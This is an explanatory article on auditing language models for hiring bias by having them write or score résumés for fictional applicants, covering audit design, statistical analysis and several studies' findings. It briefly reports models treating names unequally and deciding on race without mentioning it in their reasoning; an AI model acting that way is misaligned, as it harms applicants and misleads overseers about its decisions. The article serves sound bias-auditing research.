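# Does asking language models to invent job applicants reveal hidden bias?

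## What does it mean to test a language model with invented job applicants?

Testing a language model with invented job applicants means giving it a recruitment task about fictional people, changing one detail that signals a person's gender, ethnicity, age or other group, and comparing the results. A researcher might request a résumé for Emily Walsh, make the same request for Lakisha Washington, and repeat both many times. If the two sets of résumés differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference, because the rest of the request stayed the same. However, a name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity.

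Interest in such tests has grown with automated screening. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, and New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

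### Language models, prompts and chance

A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The text the user supplies is called the prompt. Developers train the model on very large amounts of writing, much of it from the web, and then usually train it further on human judgements of its answers. A name or job title in the prompt changes the probabilities of everything that follows, in ways that depend on this training.

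Most programs choose the next token by sampling, that is, by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The same prompt therefore yields different texts on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two words could come next in a work history, "manager" with a score of 2 and "cashier" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the program writes "manager" 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 62 percent. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time.

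Researchers who want a yes or a no from the model often set the temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most likely word. In written résumés, this can hide or exaggerate the effect of a name. A name might lower the chance of "manager" from 73 to 60 percent, and both applicants would still be managers. A much smaller drop, from 51 to 49 percent, would turn every manager into a cashier if those were the only two options. With sampling on, two résumés can differ by chance, so researchers have to compare many résumés for each name.

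### The correspondence audit

The experimental design is older than language models. Social scientists at first sent pairs of actors to job interviews to measure discrimination by employers. The actors in a pair were never exactly alike, they knew what the study was about, and they were expensive. In a correspondence audit, researchers instead send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one cue, then compare the replies.

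The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known case, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in 2004. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked them by asking people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed that check because many respondents did not read them as African-American, although both names are statistically distinctive.

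Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 percent. An applicant with an African-American name had to send about 15 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 10 for an applicant with a White name. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names.

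Because the names were assigned at random, only the names can explain the gap. The experiment could measure only callbacks, not job offers or wages, and some employers may not have noticed the name. Kline, Rose and Walters later ran a much larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), with more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. They found a smaller racial gap of 2.1 percentage points, which varied substantially between companies.

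### From employers to models

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, had language models screen résumés. They took 334 anonymised résumés from a public collection and made four versions of each, with a White or African-American, male or female name from the 2004 experiment. Then they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude v1 whether each résumé suited a given job category. They detected no gap by race or gender, but Claude v1 classified suitable women as unsuitable more often when the résumé mentioned a pregnancy or a maternity break.

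Gao and colleagues followed the later audit by Kline, Rose and Walters more closely. They asked fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to call an applicant back. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names, but none of the later models significantly did. A general finding about language models is therefore of little use without the model's name and the date.

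A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would grow suspicious, so audits of people usually show each version to a different person. A model starts every new session without any record of the last one, unless the software around it supplies one, so a researcher can give the same model both versions as often as the budget allows.

Asking the model to invent the applicant departs further from the Boston and Chicago experiment, in which researchers controlled the résumés and measured employers' replies. Here, researchers keep the prompt the same except for the name and measure differences in the résumés the model writes. The two applicants may not be equally qualified, and unequal qualifications are among the things the researchers are looking for. If the model gives Lakisha a less impressive career than Emily, that shows the name changed the text. No employer is involved, so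 the result doesn't show whether anyone would lose a job because of it.

### Author, judge and maker of test files

A model can play three roles in this research. As author, it writes recruitment text about applicants, and the researcher compares the texts across demographic cues. This kind of test is a generation probe. An open prompt gives a name, an occupation or both and leaves the model to invent the history. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach, asking GPT-3.5 for résumés based on little more than a name. A fixed-facts prompt supplies the qualifications, so the model mainly chooses how to present them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses this design, asking models to summarise synthetic résumés in which only the applicant's full name changes. It uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender.

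Even when researchers fix the facts in a résumé, a model asked to summarize it can affect a recruiter's impression of the applicant by choosing which facts to include. Veldanda and colleagues also asked their models to summarize résumés, including some that said the applicant was pregnant. Claude v1 mentioned the pregnancy in 80 to 94 percent of its summaries, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned it in 2.5 to 6 percent.

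In a scoring probe, the model acts as a judge and rates, ranks or chooses among candidates whose files differ only in a demographic cue. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rank a graduate student's CV against the same CV with four additions connected with disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership. They ran each comparison ten times. GPT-4 showed a bias against the longer CV, even though it had stronger credentials.

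How a question is asked can matter as much as the demographic cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after statistical correction. But switching from rating to ranking produced effects comparable to the demographic ones.

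In the remaining role, that of supplier, the model writes applicants that somebody uses to test a different system for bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure, developed largely at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models first write résumés with no sign of identity. They then write variants that each add one signal, such as age or a disability, and are instructed to leave the qualifications unchanged. A separate program ranks all the versions against a job description. A tendency to invent different careers for different groups would be the finding in a generation probe, but here it is a defect in the test material.

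One model can also fill two roles in the same experiment. Veldanda and colleagues, for example, had each model classify the summaries it had written. Yashwant and colleagues advise against this when a language model does the ranking, because models tend to rate their own text above comparable text from elsewhere (self-preference).

### Three meanings of hidden bias

The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts the evidence by whether a bias appears in word associations, generated text or decisions. To assess the claim that invented applicants reveal *hidden* bias, it is more useful to ask what the bias is hidden from. There are at least three answers, which call for different evidence, and the results of generation probes have to be tested against each.

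A bias may be hidden from scores, appearing when the model writes about candidates but not when it rates them. Armstrong and colleagues came close to claiming this when they reported more and larger biases in GPT-3.5's résumés than in its ratings. To show it, researchers would need to test the same model on both tasks with the same cues. They would also need to compare the sizes of the biases, which is difficult because months of invented work experience and points out of 100 have no common unit.

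A bias may also be hidden from direct questions, in the sense that the model denies it or avoids the subject. Developers train for this to some extent: alignment training suppresses overt stereotypes, as *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* notes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 passed a standard test, answering that it lacked the information on 98 percent of questions designed to tempt it into a stereotype. They then gave it and seven other models a task adapted from psychology. The model receives two names, say Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and writes one of the names after each word. The score is

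(share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1

The bias score is 0 when the words are split evenly and 1 when the split is perfectly stereotyped. In runs between March and May 2024, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. After writing short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, GPT-4 also tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White one for an executive's. However, the word task does not measure a permanent property of a model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with models that reason before they answer, and the bias shrank in some cases.

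*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studies a related kind of concealment, in the reasoning a model writes before making a decision. The paper counts a factor as an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions and the model mentions it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flips. GPT-4.1 invited 3.4 percentage points more applicants to interview when the name suggested a Black candidate, mostly without mentioning race. The paper uses "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Leaving a factor out is also a weaker form of concealment than denying it, since nobody had asked the model about race.

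Finally, a model may contain an association that affects its behaviour only in some tasks. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such an association in three small open models. They compared the internal activity produced by expert-sounding and novice-sounding sentences, and used the difference as a scale of perceived expertise. Gemma-2-2B placed users described as White or Black higher on this scale than users described as Hispanic or Asian, but the reading level of the models' answers hardly changed with race or gender. In a separate hiring task, they artificially shifted Gemma-2-9B's activity towards the novice end, and the share of applicants it would hire fell from 78 to 53 percent. The association can therefore influence hiring, but this experiment does not show how much effect a name has by itself.

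A model's behaviour alone can also hint at hidden bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four models showed little gender bias with a simple hiring prompt but clearly favoured women once the prompt included realistic context. Asking a model to write a résumé from scratch might also reveal a hidden bias, but we cannot tell from the résumé what inside the model produced it.

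## How is such a test built and analysed, step by step?

To run a generation probe, a researcher chooses a demographic cue, writes a prompt, collects many texts for each version of the cue, turns the texts into data and compares the groups. The comparison needs as much care as the prompt because a model can write thousands of résumés in a day, and with that many texts even a trivial difference will appear statistically significant if the test is careless.

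### Choosing the cue

A prompt can state the applicant's group outright. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for a reference letter about Kelly, "a 22 year old female student". This makes the group clear, but real applications seldom state it so plainly. The style of the request can also be the cue. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares requests written in styles associated with women and with men. GPT, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models tended to write plainer, more readable job applications when the request was in the style associated with women.

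Most probes use names, as correspondence audits do. Armstrong and colleagues took 32 names from a published list that earlier researchers had validated, four for each combination of gender and ethnic group. They picked names that were about equally likely to suggest a working-class or a middle-class person and unlikely to suggest an immigrant. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses the same surnames for men and women within an ethnic group, so that only the first name signals gender. First names can also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues made every applicant 40 years old and drew first names from statistics for people born in 1985.

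A model can also supply the names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a test involving fictional company founders, used 36 names that GPT-4o produced in June 2025, so that they would reflect a language model's own associations. The researchers did not check whether people had the same associations. A model asked for typical names may also produce the most stereotyped ones, which could make the differences look larger than they would be for ordinary applicants.

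A model's tokenizer may keep a common name as a single token but split a rarer one into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) finds that even names that people perceive alike can differ in how well a model's vocabulary supports them, and that this difference is detectable inside the model.

### Writing the prompt

An open prompt for a résumé might read:

> Write a one-page résumé for [NAME], who wants to work as a [OCCUPATION] in the United States. Include a date of birth, a graduation date and up to three jobs. For each job, give a title, an employer and the first and last month. Write dates as MM/YYYY and invent any detail you need.

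A script fills in the brackets and leaves every other word alone. The prompt avoids "he" and "she", which would add a second cue. It asks for dates in a fixed format so that a program can read them later. Asking for a date of birth makes age measurable but makes the résumés less realistic, because American applicants normally leave it out. The limit of three jobs keeps the résumés comparable, but it may cut short the longest careers and so shrink a real difference in experience.

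In a fixed-facts prompt, the researcher also tells the model not to add qualifications. Some prompts fall between the two types. Leininger and colleagues supplied each applicant's skills and preferences but told the models to fill in missing details realistically, so the models still had to invent part of each career.

Researchers can generate some résumés without a name to use as a baseline. If men's résumés show more experience than women's, they can use this baseline to see whether male names raise the figure, female names lower it, or both. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, left the name out of the prompt for 2,700 résumés. Armstrong and colleagues instead put "Anonymous" or "Anonymized" where the name would go. Most of the resulting résumés had no dates and contained template-like blanks, and the researchers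 dropped them from the analysis.

### Collecting the texts

The researcher sends each prompt many times, with sampling switched on and in a new session each time. The researcher also records the exact model version, the date and the temperature, because a company can replace the model behind a product name. The number of repeats depends largely on whether people or software will read the results. Armstrong and colleagues read every résumé themselves and generated ten per name. Guilbeault and colleagues used software to read theirs and generated 20 for each of 32 names in each of 54 occupations, or 34,560 in all.

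Every name should appear equally often with every occupation or profile. Otherwise a difference between jobs can look like a difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made this mistake in one of their checks in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, during a scoring test of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 lower. But the two groups of names had been paired with different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used the same applications.

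Discarding unusable texts can cause a similar problem. Models sometimes refuse, ignore the format or leave out a date, and if this happens more often for one group, dropping those texts changes the comparison. *Bias in the Tails* reports the share of unusable summaries for each of its eight groups, and the shares ranged only from 4.03 to 4.10 percent.

### Turning text into data

The most flexible method is to have people read the texts and code them using a codebook, a set of categories with rules for applying them. Armstrong and colleagues began with categories from earlier audits, such as education, gaps between jobs and work outside the United States. Two of them coded the same 80 résumés, the whole team discussed the disagreements and revised the codebook, and the two coders did another round of 80. They then divided the full set of 320 between them. They scored the seniority of each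 job as 0 for work that needs no degree, 1 for internships, 2 for entry-level jobs for graduates, and 3 for senior posts or those requiring a graduate degree. Coders who can see the name may judge the same job differently for a man and a woman, so it is safer to hide the name.

Software can extract dates and job titles from far more résumés than people can read. It then calculates the applicant's age or the length of each job, and matches job titles to a standard list of occupations. It needs rules for awkward cases, such as overlapping jobs, where adding up the lengths counts some months twice. A résumé may also state ten years of experience but list jobs that cover only six, so the researcher has to decide in advance which figure to use.

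Neither method captures tone, so researchers often borrow a distinction from social psychology between agentic language, which presents someone as assertive, influential and quick to take the initiative, and communal language, which presents someone as caring, helpful and good at maintaining relationships. The simplest measure uses a list of words for each type. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), for instance, a program counts the words from each list that appear in reference letters written for 24 women and 24 men.

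Researchers can then compare the counts with an odds ratio. Wan and colleagues calculated one for each adjective:

odds ratio = [m / (M − m)] / [f / (F − f)]

Here m is the number of times the adjective occurs in men's letters and M is the total number of adjectives in them; f and F are the same counts for women's letters. Suppose "warm" accounts for 5 of 1,000 adjectives in men's letters and 20 of 1,000 in women's. The odds ratio is about 0.25, so the odds of finding "warm" are about four times as high in the women's letters. Wan and colleagues ranked all adjectives this way and examined both ends of the ranking. Rare words can land at either end by chance, so the ranking is better for suggesting patterns than for proving them.

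Word lists also ignore context, so "she was never a leader" counts as agentic, and they miss sentences that describe someone taking charge without using a listed word. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, show two biographies that clearly differ in agency, although the lists find no agentic or communal words in either. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite sentences from real biographies in agentic and communal versions, had two people check the labels, and trained a classifier on the result. It labelled 91.69 percent of test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65 percent for word lists. However, the test favoured the classifier because GPT-3.5 Turbo had written both the training and the test sentences. Its accuracy may well be lower on résumés written by other models.

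### Training a classifier to guess the group

All these methods require the researcher to decide what to look for. Another approach is to remove names and explicit markers from the texts, then train a classifier to predict the applicant's group from what remains. If it succeeds, the texts contain demographic leakage. Leininger and colleagues used this method on German résumés, which needed extra cleaning because German job titles often show gender. For example, they changed "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater".

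The researcher first has to represent each text as numbers. A common choice is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives every word a value in every résumé:

TF-IDF = (number of times the word occurs in the résumé) × [ln(N / d) + 1]

N is the number of résumés and d is the number that contain the word. Among 1,200 résumés, a word that appears in all of them gets a multiplier of 1, and a word that appears in only 12 gets 5.6, so rare words count for more. This method ignores word order, but the researcher can see exactly which words the classifier relies on.

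Logistic regression then turns these values into a probability. With x₁, x₂ and so on for the TF-IDF values in a résumé,

P(male name) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))]

A word with a positive weight w makes a male name more likely, and a word with a negative weight makes a female name more likely. During training, the program looks for the constant b and the weights that give the smallest value of

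(sum of −ln(probability assigned to the correct group) over all training résumés) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The first part penalises wrong guesses, especially confident ones. The second part, called L1 regularisation, penalises non-zero word weights. A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, so the classifier relies on a list of words short enough for a person to inspect.

Accuracy and AUC measure how well the classifier tells the groups apart. Accuracy is the share of résumés it assigns to the correct group. Guessing between two groups of equal size would give about 0.5. AUC is the chance that it ranks a random résumé from one group above a random résumé from the other. Suppose it gives two men's résumés probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of having a male name, and two women's résumés 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies two of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 0.5, the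 same as guessing. But the man's résumé has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a man and a woman, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC can therefore show a difference between the groups that accuracy misses when the cut-off is badly placed.

The researcher has to calculate both figures on résumés that the classifier did not see in training. In a fixed-facts design, setting aside a random fifth of the résumés isn't enough. Leininger and colleagues combined 30 profiles with 40 names, so each profile produced 40 very similar résumés. Suppose a model described women with a warehouse background as "organised" and men with the same background as "strong". A classifier could learn this from some of the warehouse résumés and then do well on the others, even if it couldn't guess gender from an accountant's résumé. The researcher therefore has to put all the résumés from one profile in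 either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier is tested only on new profiles.

A fifth of 30 profiles is only six, so the result depends heavily on which six are held out. Leininger and colleagues repeated the split 30 times and looked for words that the classifier chose repeatedly. This shows how stable the result is within their 30 profiles, but it cannot replace a larger sample of profiles. The same 40 names also appear in both parts of every split. A classifier could therefore do well by learning how a model writes about those particular names, without finding anything common to men's or women's names in general. To rule this out, a researcher would have to hold out some names as well.

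### Comparing the groups

A t-test is the simplest way to compare two groups on a single measurement, such as years of experience or the share of agentic sentences. It divides the difference between the group averages by the standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary across repeats of the experiment. In large samples, chance alone rarely produces a ratio above 2 or below −2. Wan and colleagues used this test and treated each letter as an independent observation.

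A regression separates the sources of variation:

outcome = group effect + occupation effect + name effect + noise

If the outcome is the applicant's age, the group effect is the average age gap between résumés with men's names and those with women's names. The occupation effect accounts for age differences between jobs, since a model will probably make chief executives older than interns. The name effect is how much résumés for a particular name, such as Kelly, differ from the average for women's names. Noise is the variation that remains among résumés for the same name and occupation.

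Repeating the same prompt directly measures noise. In *Bias in the Tails*, each model summarised every résumé twice under the same name, and the researchers compared those repeats with summaries written under different names. Only variation beyond that seen between repeats can come from the name. They also used a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels within each matched set of summaries 1,000 times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce differences as large as the real ones. In summaries by Qwen2.5-32B that averaged 102 tokens, the largest gap between groups was 0.71 tokens. This gap was statistically significant because the experiment was so large, but it has no practical importance, so researchers should report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

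Analysts also need to allow for the number of comparisons. Even if names have no effect, a probe that measures 20 features of a résumé will produce one false finding on average at the usual 5 percent level. Vohra and Ravikiran corrected their 36 comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Each comparison has a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cue had no effect. The method sorts the 36 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/36. That comparison and all those before it count as findings. If only one comparison passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0014.

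When a probe finds no gap, the reader needs to know how large a gap it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in a set of medical rankings and ran their usual analysis. The analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero. In a generation probe, a researcher could add a year to the career of every applicant in one group and check whether the analysis detects it.

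### Why the number of names matters

Names within a group can produce quite different résumés. Armstrong and colleagues used the name Jermaine Jackson, which also belongs to a member of the Jackson 5, so a model may associate it with music. If a test has only a few names per group, one or two such names can create a gap between groups that has little to do with gender or ethnicity.

Researchers who study perception and language have long faced the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) describes a hypothetical brain-scanning experiment that compares three nouns with three verbs. Its result applies only to those six words unless the analysis treats them as a random sample from a larger set of nouns and verbs. In simulations where the items differed moderately, treating them as a random sample reduced the apparent strength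 of the effect by 17 percent with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67 percent with 64 participants and 16 items. Collecting more responses to the same few items made the usual analysis more misleading.

In a generation probe, the names are the items and the repeated résumés are the responses. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the items vary and includes that variation in the standard error. Armstrong and colleagues used such a model, with the name as a random effect. A regression that leaves out the name effect treats a thousand résumés for Kelly as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about women. A regression with a fixed term for each name can't separate the gender effect from the name effects, because each name belongs to only one gender. When every name has the same number of résumés for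 each occupation, averaging all the résumés for each name and comparing the averages gives much the same result as the mixed-effects model.

An example shows how much this can matter. Its design and age gap come from Guilbeault and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o mini in June 2024, but the amounts by which names vary are invented. There are 16 names per gender and 1,080 résumés per name, and the men are on average 1.6 years older than the women. If all the résumés were independent, the standard error would be 0.078 years and the gap would be about 20.5 times the standard error.

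If names vary, the standard error is

SE = √[ (2 / K) × (τ² + σ² / n) ]

K is the number of names per gender and n is the number of résumés per name. τ is the standard deviation between names of the same gender, and σ is the standard deviation between résumés for the same name after allowing for occupation. If τ is zero, a standard error of 0.078 implies σ is about 7.25 years.

| Standard deviation between names (τ) | Standard error, 16 names × 1,080 résumés | Gap ÷ standard error | Standard error, 16 names × 10,800 résumés | Standard error, 64 names × 270 résumés |
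|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.078 | 20.5 | 0.025 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 years | 0.19 | 8.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

If names differ by half a year, the gap is still far larger than chance would produce, but if they differ by two years, its t-statistic only just passes the usual threshold of about 2.04 for 32 names. Ten times as many résumés for the same names would barely help, because a larger n reduces only σ²/n and leaves τ² unchanged. Spreading the original number of résumés over four times as many names would roughly halve the standard error.

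More résumés therefore cannot replace more names. *AgentFairBench* uses five names per group and drops each in turn to see how much the result changes. This can reveal a single unusual name, but not whether the five are typical. *Auditing a Moving Target* has three names for each combination of gender and origin, and lists this as a limitation. With three names per gender and a standard deviation of two years between names, the standard error in the example could not fall below 1.6 years, which is as large as the gap itself.

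## What do models invent when they are given little more than a name or a job?

Some open prompts give the model a name and let it invent the career, while others give it a job and let it invent the person. A prompt that specifies less leaves more room for stereotypes, but also makes it harder to tell what caused any difference in the output.

### A name without a job

In a study published in 2024, Armstrong and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. They told the model that a named person was applying for a position in the United States, without specifying the position, and asked for the person's education, skills and up to three jobs with exact dates. They generated ten résumés for each of 32 names, for a total of 320.

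Much of what GPT-3.5 wrote was the same whatever the name. Every applicant had a bachelor's degree, and none had a higher one. All had graduated between 2010 and 2022, 72 percent of them in 2018 or later. Internships appeared on 94.4 percent of the résumés. Jobs in business and computing were common, but no applicant had worked in health care, manufacturing, transport or farming. The researchers suggested that the applicants were young because the web contains many sample résumés for students leaving college. The applicants' youth and degrees do not vary with the name, so they count as a bias only in comparison with real applicants.

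Work experience did vary with the name. The paper reports that women's résumés had 16.26 fewer months of it than men's (p = 0.022), with Asian women as an exception. That figure is easy to misread. The regression has extra terms for each combination of gender and ethnicity, and once those are included, the 16 months is the gap between White women and White men only. Adding up the published coefficients gives an average for every group:

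| Names | Men, months of experience | Women, months of experience | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.0 | 49.7 | −16.3 |
| Black | 59.1 | 53.7 | −5.4 |
| Hispanic | 57.2 | 53.3 | −3.9 |
| Asian | 48.3 | 50.4 | +2.1 |

Across the four groups, women had about six months less experience than men on average. Judging from the errors published for the separate terms, the standard error of that gap is roughly 3.3 months. The gap is therefore about 1.8 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This makes the experiment weak evidence about women in general, though it is decent evidence about White names. The exception for Asian women is also uncertain, since the term that sets them apart has a p-value of 0.060. White men stand out more clearly than women do, with more experience than any other group.

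The open prompt let GPT-3.5 choose the careers as well as their length, and it gave most of the computing and engineering jobs to men, especially Asian men, and most of the administrative, business and retail jobs to women. If it writes longer histories for some careers than for others, part of the experience gap may come from the choice of career. The regression has no term for the type of job, so it cannot separate this effect from the rest of the gap. The jobs on White women's résumés were also 0.49 points less senior on the researchers' scale than those on White men's, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.071).

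Some of the differences between careers are based on very few cases. No applicant with a Black name had an engineering job, for example, but the whole set had only 23 engineering jobs. With up to three jobs per résumé, those 23 could come from as few as eight résumés. A quarter of the names are Black, so if names had no effect, there would be about a 10 percent chance that none of those eight résumés had a Black name.

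The researchers also looked for signs of maternity leave. Nine-month gaps between jobs were unusually common, but they reflected the school year. Almost 89 percent of all gaps fell between two internships, and men's résumés had nine-month gaps about as often as women's.

The clearest ethnic difference was in signs of an immigrant background. Spanish appeared on 65 percent of the résumés for Hispanic names, and 45 percent of those for Asian names mentioned languages, most often Mandarin or Japanese. Résumés for White and Black names seldom mentioned languages, and those that did usually listed Spanish as a second language. Fifteen résumés for Asian names included work and study in Asia, and three for Hispanic names included work and study in Mexico. None of the 160 résumés for White and Black names included foreign experience. One Hispanic woman's résumé had a separate section stating that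 she held a green card, although the prompt had not asked about her right to work.

The team had picked names unlikely to suggest an immigrant, and half of those in each minority group included an English-sounding first name, so the model was adding something the names were meant not to imply. Both differences were highly significant in a chi-squared test, which compares counts between groups. But that test treats all 320 résumés as independent, and the 15 with an Asian background could come from just two of the eight Asian names. The Spanish result is more reliable because it covers 52 of the 80 résumés for Hispanic names, which must involve at least six of the eight names. It is also less clearly harmful, since Spanish is an advantage in many American jobs.

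### The same names on finished résumés

Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score résumés, using the same 32 names. They took ten real résumés from a public collection, each for a different occupation, removed signs of ethnicity and had university careers advisers correct them. The model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100 against a job description. Three separate prompts asked for an overall rating, how likely the model would be to interview the candidate, and how likely it would be to hire them. They repeated every combination of name, résumé and prompt 50 times, which gave 48,000 scores.

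The differences were small. Under the rating prompt, the regression put Asian names 1.14 points below White names, Black names 0.91 below and Hispanic names 0.75 below. Under the interview prompt, no racial gap was significant, and the estimates slightly favored the other groups over White names. Women scored 0.28 points lower than men under that prompt (p = 0.052). Under the hiring prompt, neither race nor gender had a significant effect of its own. In a pilot, the researchers had swapped the résumés of a software developer and a teacher to check that the scores fell. They did, but least clearly under the rating prompt, so the racial gaps appeared under the prompt whose scores were worst at separating suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

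Even a gap of one point overstates how differently GPT-3.5 scored the same résumé, because the regression adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who belong to the applicant's own ethnic group. That share averages 73 percent for White people across the ten occupations and 10 to 14 percent for each of the other groups. Each percentage point lowers the predicted score by 0.014, which reduces White names' predicted scores by 0.8 to 0.9 points relative to the others. With this effect included, Asian men's names scored about 0.3 points below White men's on the same résumés, and Black and Hispanic men's names scored within about 0.1 points of White men's.

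Armstrong and colleagues based their claim of "more and larger biases" in the written résumés on these two tasks. They took this as strong evidence that the biases are latent in the system, and urged other auditors to try less obvious tests. One strength of the comparison is that both tasks used the same model and names.

The researchers found more biases in the generated résumés than in the scores partly because a résumé has more features to check, including dates, degrees, languages, industries and job levels. They also revised their list of features after reading some of the résumés. Dividing each gap by the ordinary variation between repeats puts months and points on a rough common scale. On that scale, the 16-month gap between White women and White men is 0.68 standard deviations, and the six-month average for all women is 0.25. The largest racial gap in the scores is 0.23 as published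 and about 0.05 on identical résumés. The gaps in the generated résumés are still larger, but how much larger depends heavily on which figures one compares.

There is also a simpler reason for the tasks to give different results. A model that tends to give women shorter careers can do so only when it writes the dates, and in the scoring task the dates were already supplied and were the same for everyone. We would therefore expect small gaps in the scores even if the model made fair use of the information it was given, so those gaps don't show that it had a hidden bias.

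### A name and an occupation

Guilbeault and colleagues removed the uncertainty about careers by naming the occupation in the prompt. They tested GPT-4o mini on 54 occupations, from astronaut and harpist to bookkeeper and chief executive, chosen mainly from science, technology and the arts. Their article, published in *Nature* in October 2025, dates the test to June 2024 in the main text but to July and August in its reporting summary. The later dates are more likely because OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in mid-July.

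Each résumé was to include a date of birth, a graduation date, total years of relevant experience and a list of skills. In the 34,560 résumés written for a named applicant, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The résumés written without a name fell in between, so men's names raised both age and experience, and women's names lowered both.

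An age gap of 1.6 years is modest for any one applicant, but the researchers saw it as part of a wider pattern. They found that women were depicted as younger than men in more than a million online images, and they also studied word associations in older language models. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, roles associated with men were also strongly associated with age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles, where 1 would be a perfect match). In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault explained that a model writing a résumé draws on ideas about people, jobs and good candidates, with "countless opportunities for stereotypes to slip in". He added that the exact cause is nearly impossible to establish while companies keep their training methods secret. An outside researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images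 and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) also named the unknown mechanism as the study's main limitation.

According to the article, the regression that produced the 1.6 years controlled for both the applicant's name and the occupation, and the caption to the scoring results lists fixed effects for names. A regression with fixed effects for names can't estimate a separate gender effect, and the Methods section does not explain how the researchers got around this. Statistical programs often handle this redundancy by dropping one of the terms and continuing. The "gender" estimate can then be a comparison between one man's name and one woman's name, instead of between sixteen of each. The team has published its data, so anyone could check by averaging the résumés for each name.

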